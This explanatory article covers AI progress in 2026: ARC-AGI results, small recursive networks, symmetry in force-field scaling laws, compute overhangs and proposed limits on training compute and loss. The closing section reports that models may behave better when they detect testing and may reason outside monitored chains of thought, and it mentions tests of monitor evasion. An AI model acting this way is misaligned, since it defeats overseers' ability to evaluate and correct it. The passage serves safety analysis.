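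OpenAI's GPT-6.2 ranks first or ties for first on all three versions of ARC-AGI, according to ARC Prize's *Results*, a leaderboard that runs to 20 November 2026. The model scored 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1, 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2 and 100% on ARC-AGI-3.

The ARC-AGI-3 scores depend heavily on the software around the model. In ARC Prize's standard set-up, a model keeps only the notes it writes. In the other set-up, the provider adapter, it also keeps its hidden reasoning between requests, and the software condenses long conversations. The table combines figures from the leaderboard, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), a news report on this year's contest.

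| Model | With provider adapter | Standard set-up |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 100% | 70.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 99.9% | 62.7% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.7% | 81.2% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 97.5% | 49.8% |

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already reported a similar effect for GPT-5.6 Sol. With these features on, the model solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first. The features give the model no information about a game's rules, so the higher scores still reflect what it can work out for itself. Without them, it scores lower because it has to rebuild its understanding from notes.

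GPT-6 Astra also learned from less experience than people did. With the adapter, it used fewer actions than the median successful player on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected this kind of efficiency to keep distinguishing people from machines. The result is strong evidence that a model with enormous prior training can learn unfamiliar rules quickly. It doesn't close the data gap described earlier, because the model had all of that training before its first game.

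GPT-6 Astra still costs far more than human players. Its 99.9% run cost about $19,000. ARC Prize paid human participants about $12.78 per game before bonuses, so the same money would have bought almost 1,500 human attempts. More careful reasoning didn't cost more, though. In the standard set-up, the model's run at maximum effort cost $26,000 and scored 62.7%, while a run with reasoning turned off cost nearly $50,000 and scored 35.2%, perhaps because it wasted many moves.

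### Programs inside a general model

If Chollet's case for program search is right, a system should generalize better when it writes rules down explicitly. The large models seem to have reached high scores partly by doing this. ARC Prize found that GPT-6 Astra took notes on each game in a compact private notation for objects, positions and planned moves. In a separate set-up that let it run code, it wrote small programs for each game. For a maze with guards, it began with a program for navigation, added others for combat and moving patrols, and used another to check its predictions against what happened.

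Zeng and colleagues built software that has a model follow a set routine. The model writes the game's mechanism as a program, tests it against everything it has observed, and uses the program to plan its moves. In July, the software reached 99% on the public games with two Claude models that had done much worse on their own.

Entries in the yearly contest use much less hardware. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the best 2025 entry scored 24% on ARC-AGI-2 at $0.20 per puzzle. Faisal reports that this year's winner, Yi-Chia Chen, scored 91.25% and that three other teams passed 85%. The winning team on ARC-AGI-3 scored 72.56%, and nobody has claimed the $700,000 grand prize.

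A large general model also did very well in this contest. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry built on an open language model with 176 billion parameters. Storing each parameter in 3 bits instead of the usual 16 reduced their total size from 352 gigabytes to 66, and Frieder also removed some of the model's sub-networks to make it fit in memory. Several copies of the model wrote and tested programs for each puzzle, and another reviewed their answers. The system scored 87.22% on ARC-AGI-2's public leaderboard in twelve hours on four modest GPUs. The ARC-AGI-3 agents kept confirmed rules and reusable scripts in files and were not trained on the test games.

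Program search can also work without a neural network. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger tested an evolutionary search for programs that compress each puzzle's examples. People supplied the basic pattern detectors that guide the search. It solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles for $0.000035 each, more than 5,000 times cheaper than the 2025 winner, but failed on the other 87%. Combining it with the winner raised the score to 31.53% on the contest leaderboard.

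### Two small networks that revise their answers

Two tiny networks attracted a lot of attention in 2025 because they beat several of that year's large language models on ARC-AGI-1. Guan Wang and colleagues at the company Sapient Intelligence published the first, the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, which has 27 million parameters. It works in loops:

1. The network reads a starting grid and a code that identifies the puzzle.
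2. A fast module updates its internal state several times.
3. A slow module reads the result and updates its own state once.
4. After a few of these cycles, the network produces a complete answer.
5. An outer loop returns the internal states to the beginning, so that the network can improve its answer, up to 16 times.

During training, the network gets feedback after every pass through the outer loop, so it learns to improve imperfect answers.

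Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau's Tiny Recursive Model replaces the two modules with a single network of two layers and 7 million parameters. It keeps a draft answer and a separate set of numbers as working notes. It updates the notes several times, revises the draft, and repeats. Reusing the same two layers gives it the depth of a much larger network without adding parameters to fit, which is useful when examples are scarce. The paper won ARC Prize's first-place paper award for 2025.

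Both networks learned from about 1,000 puzzles, with no pretraining on text or photographs. Their developers made more puzzles from these by rotating and reflecting the grids and swapping the colours. The training set also included the worked examples from the test puzzles, but not the answers to the test questions. This is allowed because any solver gets to see those examples.

| System | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
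|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical Reasoning Model (2025) | 40.3% | 5.0% |
| Tiny Recursive Model (2025) | 44.6% | 7.8% |
| Simplified Tiny Recursive Model (2026) | 50.0% | 8.3% |
| GPT-6.2 (2026) | 98.5% | 95.8% |

The small networks' scores are for public puzzles, while GPT-6.2's are for hidden ones. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model scored 32% and 2% when ARC Prize tested it on hidden puzzles.

In August 2025, the ARC Prize team removed or replaced parts of that model to find out which ones mattered. The two-speed hierarchy it was named for contributed little, since an ordinary transformer of similar size came within about 5 percentage points. The outer loop mattered much more, with a single round of revision raising the score by 13 points. The altered copies of puzzles also mattered, although 300 per puzzle worked about as well as the 1,000 originally used.

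The team also trained a version on only the worked examples from the test puzzles. It scored 31%, compared with 41% for the full version, which also trained on other puzzles. Most of the performance therefore came from fitting each test puzzle separately, and only a small part came from ideas that carried over between puzzles.

Later results fit this analysis. *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (2026) reached the scores in the table's third row with the same data and a simpler design. It also cites URM, which used four blocks instead of two, made twice as many passes through the data, and reached 53.8% on ARC-AGI-1 and 16.0% on ARC-AGI-2. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained a small, fairly ordinary transformer in an hour and a half on one gaming GPU. The transformer matched the two recursive models on ARC-AGI-1 and scored 7% on ARC-AGI-2. Since such different designs get similar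 scores, the training method they share probably explains much of their performance.

These networks are not general learners. Because of the identifying code, a trained network can't solve a new puzzle until somebody trains it on that puzzle's examples. A version for Sudoku or mazes needs separate training and can't do ARC puzzles. Even the altered copies rely on human knowledge, because a person had to know that rotating a grid or swapping its colours usually doesn't change the underlying rule.

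The comparison with GPT-6.2 is also unfair to the small networks because they began with random weights and saw about 1,000 puzzles, while the large model was trained on a large part of the internet. Companies can also generate unlimited practice puzzles for their models, and *ARC Prize 2025* linked the leading models' reasoning scores to how well those models covered the relevant knowledge. Vakde therefore argues that ARC-AGI remains a useful test of data efficiency if one excludes language models and systems that use a lot of synthetic data.

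The small networks have also kept improving. Faisal mentions a 76-million-parameter model, trained from scratch, that scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2. That is higher than the 23.5% that ARC Prize lists for Beam 1.0, a general model released in October, and not far below the 42.4% for Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, which is about 350 times larger. The two leaderboards may not use exactly the same puzzles, but the small model is competitive with some general models, though not with the best ones.

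### Tables, graphs and molecules

ARC-AGI puzzles are artificial, but scientific data often has a known structure that a developer can build into a network. For example, listing the atoms of a molecule in a different order doesn't change the molecule. *The Illusion of Replacement* (Rezaee, 2026) reviews 186 papers on nine kinds of data to find out whether language models can do without this built-in structure.

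Language models were competitive in a few areas: tables with only a handful of labelled examples, tasks that used discrete symbols, and databases of facts whose items came with text descriptions. In these cases, general knowledge can make up for missing data. For example, a model that has read about blood pressure can guess that it matters for heart disease without data from hundreds of patients.

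Elsewhere, language models' apparent successes often had another explanation. Tan and colleagues removed the language model from three well-known systems for predicting time series, such as electricity demand, and the much smaller systems that remained did as well or better. Bordt and colleagues could not rule out that some good results on tables came from memorizing published datasets.

Fatemi and colleagues gave language models the same graph (a network of points and links) and the same question, but described the graph in different words. Accuracy changed by between 4.8 and 61.8 percentage points, depending on the task. Describing a property of data and computing with it are different abilities, so a model that can explain why the wording shouldn't matter may still be affected by it.

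Researchers who started with text alone have sometimes had to add back the structure that text leaves out. Protein researchers added codes for a molecule's three-dimensional shape, and chemists added graph-based tools when text-based models failed to track rings and branches. Rezaee concludes that specialisation has moved to other parts of the system instead of disappearing.

The review defines replacement strictly. If a language model writes a program that does the structural calculation, or calls a specialised tool, Rezaee counts it as directing the work, not replacing the specialist. That is reasonable if the question is what a network computes internally, but a supporter of scaling could say that a model that builds the right specialist whenever it needs one is what they were hoping for. Several of the studies also tested models much weaker than today's, and one person selected all the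 papers, so the review is better evidence about why language models fail than about how often the best ones still do.

A general learner doesn't have to use language. TabPFN, a network for tables, learned from a huge variety of synthetic tables, and researchers have since adapted it to time series and graphs. Its useful assumptions come mainly from pretraining, as a supporter of scaling would expect, but its training data looks nothing like internet text.

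### Symmetry and the slope of the curve

Even if a specialised network is ahead today, a general one might overtake it with enough compute. *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields* (Ngo and Ravanbakhsh, 2025) tested this for networks that predict the total energy of a group of atoms and the force on each atom from the atoms' positions. Chemists use these networks because the quantum calculations they approximate are very slow.

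If you rotate a molecule, its energy stays the same and the forces rotate with it. An ordinary network has to learn this from examples, while an equivariant network is built to follow the rule whatever its weights are. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh trained one ordinary network and three with different forms of built-in symmetry on up to 34 million molecular structures, and fitted a scaling law for compute to each. The last column of the table follows from each law's exponent.

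| Network | How it handles direction | Compute exponent | Compute needed to halve the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| MPNN | No built-in rotation rule | 0.142 | 132 times |
| EGNN | Arrows that rotate with the molecule | 0.173 | 55 times |
| GemNet-OC | Distances and angles among up to four atoms | 0.255 | 15 times |
| eSEN | More detailed directional patterns | 0.403 | 5.6 times |

Measuring training time instead of the number of operations gave the same order. This matters because equivariant networks often make poor use of GPUs.

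A method with a better scaling exponent eventually overtakes one with a constant head start, as an invented example shows. Suppose method A begins 100 times as efficient as method B, but A has an exponent of 0.15 and B has one of 0.20. B's efficiency relative to A then grows as compute to the power 0.20/0.15 − 1, or one third. B catches up once compute has grown a millionfold, and is 10 times as efficient as A once it has grown a billionfold.

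For molecules, the specialised network, eSEN, has the better exponent. The same calculation with 0.403 and 0.142 gives a power of 1.84, so each tenfold increase in eSEN's compute multiplies its advantage by about 69. On the fitted curves, the ordinary network needs 7 times as much compute to match an eSEN run of 10¹⁵ operations, and nearly 500 times as much to match one of 10¹⁶. At 10¹⁷ it needs about 34,000 times as much, but that estimate extends the ordinary network's curve far beyond the academic scale of the experiments.

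Ngo and Ravanbakhsh also tried to train the ordinary network to handle rotation. For each molecule, they added five randomly rotated copies with correctly rotated answers. Training then took six times as much compute, and the compute exponent stayed at about 0.14. In another test, they used only 1% of the data and repeated it 100 times. Rotated copies prevented the ordinary network from memorizing the data, but eSEN's lead still grew with compute.

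Network design changes the exponent far more here than it can among today's language models, according to Liu and Gore's theory. Symmetry alone may not explain the difference. A molecule of 50 atoms has 150 coordinates, and rotation accounts for only three of them, so a theory based on the number of dimensions would predict a change of about 2% in the exponent. More detailed directional patterns improved eSEN's exponent further, even though the simpler version already obeyed the rotation rule exactly. The ordinary network also got worse with more layers, which suggests that it had other weaknesses.

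A plain transformer would have been the most informative comparison, but Ngo and Ravanbakhsh left transformers out because larger ones were unstable to train. On a different geometric task, Brehmer and colleagues found that a network without built-in symmetry could match an equivariant one if it had rotated examples and enough compute. AlphaFold 3, which predicts the shapes of proteins, also works well without full built-in symmetry.

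### When to build knowledge in

The best candidates for built-in structure are facts that hold in every case, such as the effect of rotating a molecule, because a network gains nothing from being able to represent exceptions that never occur. Assumptions that only usually hold are riskier. Walton (2025) points out in *Smaller, Faster, Cheaper* that convolutional networks benefit because neighbouring pixels are closely related in most images, but a QR code changes sharply from one square to the next, so its neighbouring pixels don't help to predict each other. A more flexible network can learn when to rely on nearby pixels, given enough examples.

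Each training example for a force field requires a slow quantum calculation, so a network that learns more from each one saves a lot of money. Text and computer code are much cheaper, and nobody knows a law of language as simple and exact as rotational symmetry. These differences help explain why specialised networks have lasted longer in chemistry than in translation or conversation.

ARC-AGI fits the bitter lesson well, since general models that use a lot of computation overtook both tiny networks and hand-designed search. The force-field results are harder to reconcile with it. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh conclude that developers shouldn't leave models to discover basic symmetries, whereas Sutton wants developers to build in only methods of discovery. But Sutton's historical argument was about built-in knowledge whose benefits level off as computing power grows. In these experiments, the benefits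 of building in symmetry grew with compute, and the network still learned the rest of its chemistry from data. The results therefore conflict more with Sutton's advice than with the historical pattern he based it on.

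## What a better learning algorithm would do to forecasts

Many forecasts of AI progress start from training compute. A forecaster projects how much compute the largest training runs will use in future years, uses past models to estimate how capable the resulting models will be, and finds the year in which they pass some level of ability. The compute projection is fairly reliable for a while because data centres take years to plan and build. The estimate of ability is less reliable because it assumes that developers will keep today's method and improve it at about the usual rate. A better learning algorithm could, within months, change how much ability developers get from the same compute on existing hardware.

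Forecasts based on loss have the same weakness. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss of 0.70. Starting from its November internal model, OpenAI would reach that loss in two and a half months at the 2026 pace that METR fitted, or in about a year and a half at the earlier pace.

If scaling is the best route, ability should rise steadily with compute for as long as companies can afford more of it. If a far more data-efficient learner is possible, ability could follow the same trend for years and then jump when somebody finds that learner. The views of Sutton, LeCun and Chollet suggest that progress will stall, at least in abilities the present method can't learn, until someone has the right idea. Those who expect scaled models to discover a better method predict acceleration, because compute could then be used to run AI researchers as well as to train models. These paths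 are hard to tell apart in advance, since a jump or a stall could follow years of steady growth.

### The size of a jump

A compute overhang is hardware that already exists but could do much more with better software. Suppose a company can afford a training run of 10²⁶ operations, and someone finds an algorithm that gets the same results with 100 times less compute. The company's next run will then do what would have taken 10²⁸ operations with the old method. Pretraining compute grows about fourfold a year, according to the estimate that Kim and colleagues used, so forecasters would have expected that result only after

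log 100 / log 4 ≈ 3.3 years

If compute only doubled each year, the same discovery would equal 6.6 years of compute growth. Better software therefore changes a forecast more when compute is growing slowly.

Forecasters who already allow for better methods would be less surprised. Patel and Han's small-model experiments imply that better data and model recipes multiply efficiency by about 1.9 a year. If compute also grows fourfold a year, effective compute grows 7.6-fold a year, and a hundredfold gain equals 2.3 years of that growth.

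The discovery would also help developers with less hardware. They could use 10²⁴ operations, less than twice what training Chinchilla took in 2022, to match a model that had needed 10²⁶. Byrnes's guess about a gaming GPU implies a much larger overhang, since a chip that performs 10¹⁴ operations a second would take about 30,000 years to do 10²⁶.

This calculation applies to compute efficiency. A learner that needed 100 times less data but just as much compute would not create the same overhang, though it could greatly speed up progress in robotics and other fields where data is scarce.

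The jump nearly disappears if the hundredfold gain arrives in small steps. Spread over five years, the gain is 2.5-fold a year, not far above the 1.9-fold a forecaster might already expect. After five years, effective compute would be about four times the forecast, and progress would be only eight months ahead of it.

A method that helps only at large scale would also cause a smaller jump. In the invented example below, the new method is no better than the old one at 10²² operations and 100 times as efficient at 10²⁸, and its advantage grows as a power law in between.

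| Compute used with the new method | Gain in efficiency | Years of fourfold compute growth |
|---|---|---|
| 10²² | none | 0 |
| 10²⁴ | 4.6 times | 1.1 |
| 10²⁶ | 22 times | 2.2 |
| 10²⁸ | 100 times | 3.3 |

The company with 10²⁶ operations would get about two years' progress at once and the rest of the benefit as its training runs grew. A developer with 10²⁴ operations would gain much less, so the discovery would do less to help small developers catch up.

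### Whether progress would feed on itself

Scale-dependence also affects forecasts of a software-only intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI software faster and faster on roughly fixed hardware. Davidson explains that many models of this process depend on the ratio

r = growth rate of algorithmic efficiency / growth rate of research inputs

If r is greater than 1, doubling the research effort more than doubles efficiency. The same chips can then run more than twice as many automated researchers, and progress speeds up. If r is less than 1, each improvement leads to a smaller one, and the process fades out.

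Past growth in compute can make r look too high. In Davidson's mixture-of-experts example, developers who discover the method at 10²² operations and measure its benefit at 10²⁵ record a fourfold gain. If compute had stayed roughly fixed, as in a software-only explosion, the gain would have been only 1.1-fold.

Davidson expects the real error to be small, because he guesses that companies compare their methods every few months, before compute has grown much. But even a modest error could matter if r is close to 1. In his other invented example, a year's new methods gave a 3.3-fold gain at the new compute budget and a 2.5-fold gain at the old one. If research inputs tripled that year, r would be about 1.1 by the first measure and 0.8 by the second. Davidson wants AI companies to publish the data that would settle this.

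### What researchers expect

In March 2025, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, published its presidential panel's report on the future of AI research. The report included a survey of 475 people, most of them academics, and 76% of respondents thought it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that "scaling up current AI approaches" would yield artificial general intelligence.

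The survey is evidence that many researchers expected a change of method, but it is old for this field. OpenAI released o3 a month later, and in autumn 2026 a model solved a Millennium Prize problem. Respondents may also have had different ideas of what counts as a current approach. Someone thinking of larger pretraining runs could have answered "unlikely" and still expected reinforcement learning on the same networks to succeed. The answer "unlikely" also doesn't indicate when a successor would arrive, so it is compatible with a jump next year or a stall of several decades.

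### Limits on training compute

Lawmakers have also relied on training compute. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, January 2025) warned that governments' efforts to regulate advanced AI largely assumed that models would become more capable through larger pretraining runs. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act use a threshold of 10²⁶ operations to identify frontier models, according to 机器之心. Anthropic has since disclosed that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 fell below that threshold.

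Compute used to be a better guide to a model's abilities. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies* notes that pretraining made up 90–99% of training compute when legislators drafted the EU AI Act. Developers now also use compute to generate synthetic data, train smaller models to imitate larger ones, and teach models to reason. Regulations often don't count this compute, even though it can make models much more capable.

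Anthropic's Sam McCandlish has said a threshold of 10²⁶ operations could miss some capable models, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese-language news report. Since June, the company has recommended 10²⁵ for large developers, although McCandlish thinks this might affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors. A developer with the hundredfold better algorithm could match a 10²⁶ run using 10²⁴ operations, which is below even the lower threshold. Regulators could keep lowering the threshold, but each reduction would also cover weaker models trained with older methods.

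International agreements that rely on monitoring large computer clusters have a similar problem. In *backslashN's Shortform*, the forum user backslashN (2026) describes Plan A, a proposal that would let researchers publish better algorithms because inspectors would monitor every cluster large enough to use them. backslashN worries that Anthropic's figures imply dangerous models are within reach of unmonitored clusters, or soon will be. Vladimir Nesov points out in a reply that Anthropic's statement covered most of its models but not all, so the strongest ones, Mythos and Fable, could have used more computing power.

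### Limits on pretraining loss

Pachocki published OpenAI's losses to support a proposal for common limits on training, which Davidmanheim (2026) quotes in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*. Developers would not cross a limit based on perplexity and other measurements until they had met a concrete goal in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. One possible goal is to develop a successor to the monitors that check models' chains of thought for signs of misbehaviour.

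A limit on loss would apply to some changes of method that a limit on compute would not. If the hundredfold better algorithm still predicted text, it would reach the loss limit with a hundredth of the compute, and the developer would have to stop there. A developer can also measure loss before starting reinforcement learning.

Kaplan names three drawbacks to using loss as a limit, which 机器之心 describes in detail.

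First, loss doesn't measure the gains from reinforcement learning. For example, a loss limit of 0.89 would have ruled out GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which is more capable.

Ivanov's comparison of open models at equal loss suggests how much progress could continue under a limit on loss. It covers 19 reasoning models released from January 2025 to July 2026, with 8 billion to a trillion parameters. A linear fit using their losses and release dates implies that scores at equal loss rise by 6.9 points a year, which is 52% of the open frontier's 13.3 points (95% interval 35% to 75%). If the result holds for leading closed models, such a limit could at most roughly halve the speed of progress.

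Ivanov isn't sure it carries over. Companies under a limit would probably put more effort into post-training, which could raise the 52%, or they might use up the easy gains and lower it. He also left out DeepSeek V4 Pro, which was too large for his machine. The data came from existing language models, so the estimate can't show how fast an entirely different kind of learner might improve.

Kaplan's second drawback is that companies could make loss look worse at almost no commercial cost, because customers will pay for a useful model whatever its loss. Companies might change how the learning rate falls at the end of training, add another training objective, or switch to text diffusion, which generates text by gradually refining it instead of predicting one token at a time. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme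 example. A model that never outputs the letter Z gives it a probability of zero, so its perplexity is infinite on any text that contains a Z, yet it could still be extremely capable. Auditors would notice that trick, but they would find it harder to tell whether an unusual training objective was an attempt to cheat or a real improvement.

The third drawback is that a limit would encourage companies to apply heavier reinforcement learning to smaller pretrained models, which Kaplan thinks could be more dangerous. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement-learning environments, and heavy training can turn one badly designed reward into serious misbehaviour. Kaplan also reports that in automated audits of four recent Claude models, the misalignment score (lower is better) fell from 3.19 for the smallest, Haiku 5.5, to 2.67 for the largest, Fable 5.2.

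Kaplan calls this evidence preliminary because Fable 5.2 showed the most awareness of being tested and may have behaved better for that reason. Stronger pretrained models can also do more reasoning outside their visible chain of thought, where monitors can't read it. Kaplan accepts this but expects monitoring models to improve too. The audits compare models that Anthropic trained without a loss limit, so they don't directly test what companies would do under one.

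Comparing models from different companies would also be difficult. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic's shorter tokens would make its models look closer to a shared limit than OpenAI's. Measuring surprisal per byte on the same text would largely avoid this problem.

### Progress that builds up behind a limit

A limit on loss could create an overhang of its own. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that companies could use the wait to look for better ways to train models. At the 7.6-fold yearly growth used above, a company that waited two years would have 58 times as much effective compute for its next large run. If the limit then ended suddenly, much of the delayed progress could arrive at once. Larsen and colleagues add that someone could leak or steal the unused methods while the limit is in place.

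They still support a limit because the time gained could outweigh the drawbacks of the later jump, and because companies could relax the limit gradually. They would also prefer to restrict research on better algorithms. They think post-training alone may be enough to turn today's pretrained models into a superhuman AI researcher, which could then help build smarter AI without lowering pretraining loss.

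A different kind of learner might not have a comparable loss. The systems that LeCun, Sutton and Chollet want to build don't have to predict the next token of a text, so any of them could become very capable without reaching a loss limit.

Tests of what a trained system can do would cover such learners better. According to 机器之心, Anthropic proposes to keep loss as an early warning. It would combine loss with capability scores taken after training, tests of whether models can evade monitors, and measures of how much AI speeds up AI research. Independent evaluators inside the companies would test unreleased models, and developers would wait some days before using a new frontier model for research on AI capabilities.

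Capability tests come later than loss measurements because a developer has to finish training the system first. If a new algorithm caused a large jump in capability in one training run, evaluators would discover it only after the more capable system existed.
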